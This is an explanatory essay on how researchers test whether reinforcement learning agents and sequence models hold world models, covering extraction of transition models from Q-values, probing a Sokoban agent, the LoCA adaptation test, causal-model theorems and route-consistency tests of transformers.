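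With only one reward, an agent's Q-values may not identify the kernel, even if the experimenter varies the policy and the discount factor. Suppose an action leads to one of three rooms that the agent can never leave, and the rooms give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at every step. An equal chance of each room has the same expected reward at every step as a certainty of the middle room, so the two have the same Q-value at every discount factor. Changing the policy doesn't separate them either, because nothing the agent does in the rooms matters. Choosing different rewards for the rooms would only change which sets of probabilities give the same Q-value, since the experimenter would still have two equations (the probabilities add up to 1, and the average reward is known) for three unknowns. Letcher and colleagues use this construction to prove that, for any number of states from four upwards, there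 are environments in which no single reward identifies the kernel, even from the Q-values of all policies at all discount factors. Adding a second task that rewards only the middle room would identify the probabilities in this example.

These requirements are much lighter than those for choices. Letcher, Richardson and Foerster compare the two in an earlier draft of *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, using an environment with 100 states and 10 actions. By their count, the theorem of Richens and colleagues needs competence at 10 million goals to a depth of 100, while Letcher and colleagues' theorem needs Q-values for 100 rewards. The requirements are also lighter than those of Grimm and colleagues' bound, which needs several policies as well as several functions. Q-values avoid the need for several policies because they cover even the actions that a policy doesn't take.

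However, transition probabilities estimated from Q-values are sensitive to errors in those values. If the reward for entering B is 0.01 instead of 1, the Q-value of "left" is 0.003, and an error of only 0.001 shifts the estimated probability of B by 0.1. Tasks that barely distinguish two states therefore give poor estimates, even if they identify the kernel in theory.

### What did the extracted models get right?

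Letcher and colleagues trained agents with a form of Q-learning in three versions of Four Rooms, each with 68 cells. They extracted a model from each agent's Q-values and used it to plan for two tasks the agent hadn't trained on, which involved reaching a target while avoiding certain unsafe cells. They then scored the plans in the real environment.

| Version | What is random | Training goals | Shortfall from the best possible return |
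|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Nothing | 1 | None |
| Windy | Half of all moves veer to one side | 4 | About 1% |
| Teleporting | Four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | About 0.1% |

The deterministic agents' rewards included random noise, as recommended for applying the theorem. In the windy version, the experimenters gave the extraction procedure the constraint that a move could end only in the agent's own cell or one of the four neighbouring cells.

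In the teleporting version, 20 goals were enough although the theorem for stochastic environments requires 68, perhaps partly because 64 of the 68 cells are still deterministic. The plans are also a lenient check on the four teleporting cells, because one of the two new tasks marked them all as unsafe. A planner could do well at that task without an accurate model of where those cells lead. Using too few goals can lead to bad plans. In a gridworld in the earlier draft, Letcher and colleagues needed 40 goals for a fully correct model. A model from 30 goals led to a dangerous plan, and one from 35 goals led to a detour.

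Their most striking results come from Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The state consists of two joint angles, which determine the fingertip's position, and two angular velocities. The agents trained on only four goals, each to bring the fingertip within 0.2 of a given point. The Q-values they learned were inaccurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012.

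Poor Q-values can give a good model because P-learning depends more on their consistency than on their accuracy. Away from the goal the reward is zero, so the equation requires only that the Q-value of an action equal 0.99 (the discount factor) times the value of the next state. An agent that overestimates every value by half satisfies this as well as one with perfect values. Q-learning trains agents to satisfy the same equation on real transitions, so where training has worked, the real next state is close to a solution.

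The experimenters then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for three goals unlike those in training: reaching a more distant point, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of angular velocities. All three policies were close to optimal on the real arm.

This is evidence against the assumption that an agent encodes only what is specified in its tasks. The original agent took only fingertip positions as goals and couldn't receive velocity goals, so it would have failed a behavioural test that used them. Its Q-values nevertheless contained the information that another planner needed.

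However, how soon the fingertip reaches a position depends on how fast the arm is already moving, so a good value estimate has to take velocity into account. By contrast, correct Q-values in the maze would be the same whatever the irrelevant lamp did next, so P-learning could not recover the lamp's dynamics from them. Letcher and colleagues include this limit in their hypothesis, which is that agents trained on a few goals about some variables tend to encode an accurate model of all the variables that depend on one another.

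### How much of the accuracy comes from the agent?

Although Reacher is continuous, it is also deterministic, so the next state after each action is just four unknown numbers. Four goals give four equations, which are generally enough to narrow the next state to a set of isolated candidates, though not always to one. For a different kind of reward and sufficiently smooth value functions, Letcher and colleagues prove that $2d+1$ goals are enough in a deterministic environment whose state has $d$ dimensions, which would be nine in Reacher.

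The extraction network can help choose among the candidates. It calculates the next state by adding a change to the current state, and before training that change is close to zero, so it starts near the right answer in any environment where a single step changes little. Adamczyk had suggested using smoothness deliberately this way, by considering only candidates near the current state, and also suggested comparing several value functions to eliminate more candidates.

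This starting point also makes small errors less impressive than they look. Errors are usually normalised by the variance of the states. If a typical step moves each variable by 1% of its standard deviation, a model that predicts no change has a normalised error of 0.0001.

In the MountainCar experiment, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the extracted model's error can be roughly compared with the error from predicting no change in position. Positions run from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocities from −0.07 to 0.07, and each step changes the position by the current velocity, so predicting no change in position would give an error of about 0.006. The extracted model's error, over position and velocity together, was 0.0067.

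So the error figures alone don't show that the model came from the agent. The plans are better evidence, because planning with the extracted model worked for new goals in MountainCar too. In a model where nothing changes, the car would never move and no plan would reach a goal. One of the new goals was to reach the top of the hill without exceeding a speed of 0.05, although the fastest route requires at least 0.06.

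The best control is a comparison of 42 network sizes for the Reacher agent, with ten training runs for each. The extraction network was the same throughout, so differences in the extracted models must come mainly from the agents. Agents that earned higher returns gave more accurate models. The rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98, but rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, and the ordinary correlation was weaker, at −0.82. Return also had a correlation of 0.95 with how well policies trained in the extracted model did on new goals.

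The experiments neither run P-learning on an untrained agent nor score a model that predicts no change, which would be the most direct controls. An untrained agent would be a useful comparison because P-learning almost always returns a unique best-fitting model when there are at least as many goals as states, even if the Q-values are arbitrary. Only the model's accuracy is therefore evidence that the agent learned anything. In deterministic Four Rooms, the model's error fell to zero as the agent trained, so its accuracy there is unlikely to come from the extraction procedure alone.

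Also in MountainCar, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models also shared most of their errors, and this could be explained equally well by a shared extraction network or by the agents' shared understanding of the hill.

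The agents may also have learned from more than four goals. Training used hindsight experience replay, which usually relabels an old episode as if a state the agent reached had been its goal. The relabelled goals may have included many positions, though the extraction used Q-values for only the four original goals.

### Reading activations with probes

P-learning works only for agents that learn Q-values, and Letcher and colleagues have not extended it to environments that the agent can't fully observe. But every neural network has activations, and researchers usually read them with a probe. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score $w_k^\top g$, where $g$ is a list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Researchers train the weights on examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones.

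*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used probes to look for plans in the model-free Sokoban agent. The agent's network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight board. For each square, the probes had to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer was one of the four directions, or "never" if the event would not happen in the rest of the episode.

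The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the experimenters could fill them in only after each episode. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

A successful probe does not by itself show that the agent computed its route. The board and the agent's policy together determine the agent's future moves, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the route from a picture of the board even if the agent had not. Richens and colleagues raise this problem, noting that supervised methods can leave it unclear whether a model is in the agent, the probe or both.

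The Sokoban experimenters guarded against this by keeping their main probes small and comparing them with similar probes trained on the raw board. The main probes had only 160 weights and saw the activations for a single square, so they had little capacity to work out a route themselves. The probes trained on the board did far worse. Letting the probes also see the eight surrounding squares greatly improved those trained on the board but hardly improved those trained on the activations, which suggests that the agent had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

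The probes also showed the plans developing. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately as the steps passed, even though the board had not changed. In some levels, the decoded plan pushed a box along a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. The experimenters describe the process as a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from examples like these, so it is weaker than their evidence that the plans exist.

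### From decodable information to information the agent uses

A probe can also detect information that the agent never uses, such as the inert representations that Lepori and colleagues found in language models. P-learning can likewise recover information that the agent never uses. The Reacher agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it uses a model of the arm to do so.

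To test whether an agent uses a representation, researchers change it and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. In the Sokoban study, they added the probe's own weights for an answer to the activations at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This makes the probe more likely to output answer $k$ there. If the agent relies on the same information, it should act as if it now planned $k$.

The experimenters built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short route. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent itself in one set of 200 levels and for a box in another set of 200. For comparison, the experimenters repeated everything with random weights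 of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's path: probe weights | Box's path: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked as well, perhaps because almost any disturbance can push the agent off the short route when there is only one other route. Their success rates also varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's path. The result for boxes in layer 1 is therefore only modest evidence, but the layer 3 result is much stronger because random disturbances there almost never produced the long route.

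The added weights seem to change the agent's plan rather than simply steer its next move. Many of the altered squares were ones that the agent would reach only later, or not at all. In the examples shown, the plan decoded a few steps after the intervention also followed the new route.

This is good evidence of planning by the study's definition, which requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. It is less direct evidence of a transition model, because the probes recover what the agent expects to do and where the boxes will go as a result, while a transition kernel also covers actions the agent does not intend to take. However, the agent forms sensible plans in unfamiliar levels, including some with extra boxes or with walls that appear during play. Stored routes would not explain this, so the agent probably has some general information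 about how moves and pushes work.

### Is evidence from interventions circular?

Richens and colleagues argue that using interventions to establish that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. Researchers who use this method alter the supposed model and look for consistency, meaning that the agent adapts its behaviour as if the world itself had changed. According to Richens and colleagues, this amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Assuming consistency therefore means assuming that the agent has a model.

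In the Sokoban study, researchers measured consistency; if they had taken it for granted, the objection would be decisive. The agent could have ignored the altered activations or failed to solve the level, and with random weights it usually did one or the other. Inferring a model from observed competence is no more circular than the main theorem of Richens and colleagues, which also moves from competence to a model.

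The objection has more force when an intervention fails. An agent that doesn't respond as expected may have no model, but it may also have a model that the probe missed, or it may plan badly once its activations are altered. Only an agent that copes well with interference can pass, so failing is weak evidence that the agent has no model. The objection also applies when researchers try many layers and strengths of intervention and count only those that produce consistent behaviour, because this selection guarantees the result. The Sokoban study avoids this by reporting all three layers.

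Richens and colleagues accept that probing may reveal knowledge that their method misses. But researchers still measure the effect of an intervention by the agent's behaviour on tasks that someone has chosen. The 400 Sokoban levels came from 50 hand-made designs, which the experimenters rotated and reflected, and each level offered a short route and a long one. The agent's success in these levels shows that it follows the plan in its activations, but not whether it could predict the result of a push that belongs to neither route.

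## Do tests that change the task midway detect a model?

An agent that knows how its environment works can learn something in one place and act on it in another. An experimenter can test for this from behaviour alone by changing a reward after training.

Suppose entering room B in the maze earns a reward of 1 and entering D earns 0.8, with a discount factor of 0.9. At the junction, "right" is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and "left" is worth 0.3, so a trained agent goes right. The experimenter then lowers the reward for D to 0.2 and starts every episode in room C. The agent discovers the new reward but never visits the junction. When an episode next starts at the junction, "right" is worth 0.18, so the agent should go left.

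An agent that plans with a model can work this out immediately. A model-free agent that updates its estimates only for the actions it takes still has a value of 0.72 stored for "right", so it goes right. A few trips from the junction would correct that estimate, so the agent must not practise there before the test.

Researchers have run tests like this on rats since the 1980s. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, they usually pair the food reward with an injection that makes the rat ill. If the rat later keeps doing what used to earn the food, they call the behaviour habitual, and if it stops, they call it goal-directed. An experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* shows why the rat must not receive the food during the test. When pressing a lever produced no sucrose pellets, rats that had acquired an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as control rats. Once pressing produced pellets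 again, they pressed less than the control rats, so an experimenter who ran only this second test could have mistaken a habit for planning.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues turned this idea into a test for reinforcement learning agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2, far apart from each other. A zone around T1 works like a one-way street, so an agent that enters it can't get out. The test has three phases:

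1. The agent trains until it stops improving. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, so the best policy heads for T1 from almost everywhere.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1, and every episode starts inside the zone around T1. The agent experiences the new reward but sees nothing outside the zone.
3. The agent trains in the whole environment with the new reward. The experimenter regularly pauses training, starts the agent about midway between T1 and T2, and records how often it reaches T2 in time.

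An ideal agent goes to T2 from the first check onwards. The LoCA regret measures how far an agent falls short of this:

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of episodes at the $i$-th check in which the agent reaches T2, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between checks.

The researchers tried the test on a small grid and on Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, T1 is at the top of the hill and T2 is at the bottom, where the car has to nearly stop. For comparison, they measured the regret of agents that learned the new task from scratch. Sarsa(λ) is a model-free method.

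| Environment | Agent | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Learns a model and plans for every state | 7,290 | 0 |
| Grid | The same, but learns the model ten times more slowly | 78,790 | 0 |
| Grid | Learns a model but updates only the current state's value | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Grid | Sarsa(λ) | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, setting with the lowest LoCA regret | 15,210 | 2,240 |
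| Mountain Car | MuZero, setting with the highest LoCA regret | 14,450 | 6,120 |
| Mountain Car | Sarsa(λ) | 12,550 | 7,300 |

The test separates learning speed from the use of a model, since even the slow learner on the grid had no LoCA regret. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa(λ) but fell well short of the ideal. Doubling its search simulations from 50 to 100 made little difference.

One possible reason is that MuZero's model depends on the agent's usual behaviour. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this on the grid with models that predict several steps ahead from a state and a single action. Such predictions depend on the agent's later actions, so the models assume its old policy. Going from one-step to five-step predictions helped the agent learn a task from scratch, reducing its regret from 42,980 to 34,510, but made it worse at adapting to another task, raising the LoCA regret from 1,680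 to 34,770.

### Why did model-based agents fail?

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the agent gets experience everywhere in the third phase, and almost any learning method improves with that. So MuZero's lower regret doesn't show that it was partly using a model. They changed the test to pass or fail. An agent passes if it does well in the first phase and then, while training only in the zone around T1 in the second phase, comes close to the best possible return from starting points all over the environment.

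Three agents learned models of a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. They did about equally well in the first phase, but only one passed the test. The one that passed had a one-step model and updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step. The second had the same kind of model but updated only the value of the state it was in, so what it learned about T1 never changed its values for states outside the zone. The third used two-step predictions, which assumed its old policy.

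The two agents that failed both had a model, but they scored lower in the second phase than Sarsa(λ), which has none. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn models from images, on a simulated arm with two targets, and both failed. These agents train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. When the buffer still held old data in the second phase, the agents overestimated the reward at T1. Emptying it before that phase let them learn the new reward at T1, but they forgot the rewards everywhere else.

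| Cause of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| No model | Sarsa(λ) |
| Predictions that assume the old policy | The agent with two-step predictions |
| Planning that doesn't spread the news | The agent that updated only its current state |
| Outdated rewards in memory | DreamerV2 with its old data |
| Forgotten rewards elsewhere | DreamerV2 with its buffer emptied |

MuZero's failure probably belongs in the third row. Wan and colleagues note that the value targets stored with its recorded games don't change outside the zone during the second phase. MuZero's search can't make up for this, because 50 simulations can reach at most 50 steps ahead, and getting to either end of the Mountain Car task takes about 80 to 120 steps. So MuZero would probably have failed even with a perfect dynamics model.

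### What the replay-buffer remedy shows

An ordinary replay buffer discards its oldest data first. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a buffer that instead discards the oldest data from the neighbourhood of each new observation. This quickly removes outdated rewards at T1 while keeping data about the rest of the environment. The agent learns which states are neighbours from an initial period of random exploration.

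With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all passed. On Mountain Car, the Dyna agent needed only about 30,000 stored samples, but with an ordinary buffer it failed even with 4.5 million. At the end of the second phase of the arm task, DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1. That is more than the 2 available at T2, so its predictions still favoured T1. With the new buffer, it correctly predicted about 1.

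For PlaNet and DreamerV2, the researchers deleted only the outdated rewards and kept the old records of movement, which were still accurate because the dynamics hadn't changed. This suggests that the original agents' main problem was with rewards, not dynamics.

A follow-up, *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024), gives stronger evidence. It gave the model separate reward predictors for T1, T2 and everywhere else. When the reward at T1 changed, the agent froze its whole model except the predictor for T1. PlaNet and Dreamer agents with these models passed, and they adapted faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer. Their dynamics were frozen, so what they had learned about movement in the first phase must have been enough to find T2. An ordinary Dreamer agent's dynamics may be somewhat worse, because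 these agents also trained on equal amounts of data from each region. Even so, an ordinary agent's failure is weak evidence that it doesn't know the dynamics.

The result can also depend on when the experimenter measures performance. In a small grid world, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that Dyna agents with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best possible return early in the second phase, but got worse as the buffer lost its data from the first phase.

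### What does a pass show?

An agent with a wrong model can pass these tests, just as it can pass a single task. When the reward for D falls from 0.8 to 0.2, both the fifty-fifty agent and the accurate agent switch from right to left. If the reward falls only to 0.5, "right" is worth 0.45. The accurate agent stays with "right", but the fifty-fifty agent switches because it values "left" at 0.5. The size of the change therefore determines which errors the test can expose. In LoCA the new rewards are 1 and 2, so an agent can pass if it knows a route to T2 and roughly how far away it is.

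An agent can also respond to a changed reward without predicting one step at a time. It could store a successor representation, which gives the expected discounted number of future visits to each state under its current policy. *Reward Bases* shows how values follow from this:

$$V = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots)\,r = M r$$

Here $T$ contains the transition probabilities under the policy, $r$ the rewards, and $M$ the expected visits. The agent can learn $M$ directly from experience, and when a reward changes, it only has to multiply $M$ by the new $r$. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that choices that look model-based can come from this kind of learning.

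In the maze, such an agent would store a weight of 0.9 for reaching D after "right". When the reward for D falls to 0.2, it calculates 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and correctly goes left. It would probably fail LoCA, though, because its stored visits reflect the old policy, which heads for T1 from almost everywhere and so rarely reaches T2.

Changing the dynamics exposes this shortcut in the maze too. Suppose the reward for D stays at 0.8 but C now leads straight to the exit. After some episodes that start in C, an agent with a one-step model can work out that "right" no longer leads to D. The other agent still has 0.9 stored for "right" at the junction, so it keeps going right.

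*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment on people that includes both kinds of change. Participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, with a different reward after each sequence. They then saw shorter sequences that began with the second stimulus. In one condition the rewards were swapped, and in the other the third stimuli were swapped, each keeping its original reward. Finally, participants chose between the two opening stimuli, which they hadn't seen since the change. The better opening stimulus had changed in both conditions, but someone who had stored only which final stimulus each opening led to would choose wrongly in the second.

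### Why changed environments require more knowledge

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned a causal model. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it predicts what happens when someone interferes with a variable.

The theorem covers interventions that change a variable without reference to the others, such as fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which intervention $\sigma$ has taken place but can't retrain. For every such $\sigma$, its policy $\pi_\sigma$ must satisfy

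$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

where $U$ is the agent's reward, $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy after the change, and $\delta$ is the largest shortfall allowed. If $\delta$ is 0, the agent's policies determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect its reward, directly or indirectly. If $\delta$ is small, they determine an approximation whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$, though it may miss weak influences.

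The result holds for almost all tasks in which the best policy depends on the environment. The exceptions include finely balanced cases where a variable never changes the average reward, so the agent's choices cannot reveal it.

An agent can pursue new goals successfully without having the right causal model. Suppose there are storms on 30% of days, and a barometer reads low on 90% of stormy days and 10% of other days. After a low reading, the chance of a storm is 79%. These figures fit a model in which storms make the reading fall and one in which low readings cause storms, because both can give the same probabilities for every combination of weather and reading. An agent that only decides whether to carry an umbrella could therefore make the best choice for any reward, even if it mistakenly believed that low readings cause storms.

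Now suppose someone forces the needle to "low" on a share $q$ of days, whatever the weather. The agent knows $q$ but not which days these are. If storms affect the reading, the chance of a storm after a low reading is

$$\frac{0.3\,(0.9 + 0.1q)}{0.34 + 0.66q}$$

The probability of a storm drops below 50% when $q$ exceeds one third. If readings caused storms, it would stay at 79%. An agent that carries an umbrella only when a storm is more likely than not will stop carrying it at $q = 1/3$ if its model is right, and will never stop if it models readings as causing storms. The proof uses switching points like this one to recover the causal model.

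Richens and Everitt also show that the best policies for one goal, under all these interventions, are enough to work out the best policy for any other goal that depends on the same variables. The barometer example shows that the reverse doesn't hold. The later theorem of Richens and colleagues varies the goals and keeps the environment's dynamics fixed. It recovers the effects of the agent's own actions, but not necessarily what would happen if someone tampered with the environment.

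The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables its reward depends on, which excludes most reinforcement learning. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. Both results require the agent to cope with a very large set of changes. Richens and Everitt expect a smaller set to reveal only part of the causal model.

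A test that changes one mechanism may show almost nothing about whether an agent has learned the change. Alver and colleagues added a version of LoCA in which the zone around T1 also becomes slippery, so that moves there go wrong with probability 0.2. Their agents with frozen dynamics could not learn about the slipping, but they did about as well as before. Avoiding T1 was still the best response, whether or not the agent knew that the zone was slippery.

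### Tests of newer agents

Several recent experiments with DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, change the dynamics without changing the rewards. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), a trained agent's predictions for a simulated walking figure closely matched the measurements until gravity rose by 50%. Some predictions then went wrong, but others, such as the position of the right foot, showed no notable change.

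*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent built on DreamerV3 took about 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulated car to a real one, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in the real car's dynamics. The paper leaves changed rewards to future work. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) reverses the approach of Alver and colleagues by freezing the reward predictor and updating only the transition model.

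The agents in the car and space-robot experiments learn from new experience after the change, which a model-free agent can also do. Their success is therefore weaker evidence of a model than passing LoCA would be.

Failure after a change in dynamics is also ambiguous. *Library of Hands* (2026) tests a planner whose "hands", the interface through which it acts, change and later change back. A small correction to that interface more than doubled the planner's success while the world model stayed frozen. Much of the original failure therefore didn't come from physics missing from the world model.

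It is still unclear how well the newest agents would do on LoCA. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) discuss the test using the 2022 results for PlaNet and DreamerV2. They also cite a comparison in which DreamerV3 forgot much of what it had learned on earlier Atari games, while an agent with a different replay method retained more. They find no agent in the work they review that has been shown to keep revising its model throughout one uninterrupted lifetime while preserving the parts that are still correct.

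## How do these limits affect tests of language models and other sequence models?

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word, a piece of a word or some other symbol) in a sequence. Prediction is therefore its task, and it needs only the distinctions that change its predictions.

Those distinctions depend on what the sequences record. Suppose a model learns from records of someone moving through the maze and choosing "left" or "right" at random at every step. If the records include room names, the model has to learn how often "left" leads to B, because it must predict what follows "J, left". But if the records list only the moves and mark the end of each run, a room affects the model's predictions only through the number of moves remaining. A run that starts with "left" ends after one more move, and a run that starts with "right" ends after two more. The model can then merge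 A, B and D, just as an agent can in the exit task, and the odds of reaching A rather than B never affect its predictions.

### Valid steps without a coherent map

A common test of a sequence model's world model measures how often its top prediction is a valid next step, such as a legal move in a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that this test can be misleading. They consider environments with finitely many states, in which each token either leads to a definite next state or is invalid. A model that identifies the exact set of valid next tokens after every sequence has recovered all the rules, but a model can get nearly all of these sets right while encoding nothing about the environment's state.

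In one example game, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is valid if its column has space. A model that picks columns at random ignores the board. But if each column holds 1,000 discs, more than 99% of possible boards have no full column, so any move the model makes on those boards is valid.

Two boards with no full columns allow the same next moves, but one of them may run out of space sooner. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, if two states are really different, some continuation is valid from one and not from the other. That continuation may be long, so a test of single steps can miss the difference. Testing the continuation itself can show that a model confuses the two states, just as the function that is 1 only at B exposed errors that the exit task could not.

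Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and calculates

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\big|\,B(q_1,q_2) \cap \big(L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2)\big)\,\big|}{\big|\,B(q_1,q_2)\,\big|}$$

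Here $B(q_1,q_2)$ is the set of shortest continuations that are valid from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $L_m(s)$ is the set of continuations that the model allows after $s$. The model allows a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%. Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer (the type of network used in most language models) learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

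| Training routes | Top direction valid | Probe finds current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes produced the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. But when the experimenters forced detours by replacing 1% of its directions with other valid ones, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its directions replaced.

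I don't think the shortest-route model's low distinction recall shows that it failed to learn its task. The test counts every drivable route as valid, but this model was trained only on shortest routes. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would also have low recall, because it would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The detours also put the model in situations its training never included. Its low compression score is harder to explain this way, because the shortest way onwards from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. But the test's sequences came from random walks, which seldom look like shortest routes.

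The model trained on random walks is the fairer case, and its compression score was 0.50. The experimenters sampled 30 continuations for each pair of sequences, and a single disallowed token made the pair fail. If each continuation had 40 directions, each pair would face 1,200 checks, and a disallowed token at about one step in 1,700 would fail half the pairs. The same model scored 100% when the test covered only the next step.

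But its mistakes were not random. Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted the model's routes, adding a street only when a route required one. This map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead drew a map from real routes, corrupted at random at the same rate as the model's errors, it was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

The routes behind these maps also show that a score can depend on the choice of tasks. The random-walk model's routes were valid 99% of the time on the original test pairs, but about 80% of the time when the experimenters drew origins and destinations evenly from the whole map.

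Language models showed a similar gap on a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 always answered correctly when the clues fixed everyone's seat. For the compression test, the experimenters gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible and asked whether a further statement was consistent with each. GPT-4 passed for only 21% of the states tested. It failed a state if it gave different answers for any of five statements, so it must have been inconsistent on roughly a quarter of the statements, which is too often for the test's strictness to explain the low score. The best of the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, was Qwen 1.5 (110B), which passed for 53%.

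### Can a model that predicts orbits work out forces?

A model can also represent the state but not rely on it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They briefly fine-tune a trained model on a small amount of data from a new task whose answers depend only on the state, then look at how it extrapolates. Repeating this with many tasks reveals the model's inductive bias, its tendency towards some generalisations over others.

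When there are finitely many states and the answers are 0 or 1, the method produces two scores:

$$R = \Pr\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad D = 1 - \Pr\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the state that sequence $x$ leads to, $\hat m(x)$ is the model's answer after the extra training, and the probabilities are averages over the new tasks. $R$ is high if the model gives the same answer for different sequences that lead to the same state, and $D$ is high if it often gives different answers for different states. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

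The best-known result uses a continuous version of the method. The researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences, and it predicted positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search returned a different and meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, one of them proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

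The training task gave reason to expect some difficulty. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. Like the colour of the lamp in the maze, the planet's mass was therefore not needed to predict positions, and the model had no way to infer it.

But missing masses can't be the whole explanation. The extra training included two labelled points from every test orbit, which is enough to work out the combined effect of the two masses on that orbit. The recovered law was also wrong when the experimenters repeated the test with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose masses can be worked out from their movements. The model had the positions it needed, but extra training on the forces in about 9,000 simulated systems did not lead it to an inverse-square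 law.

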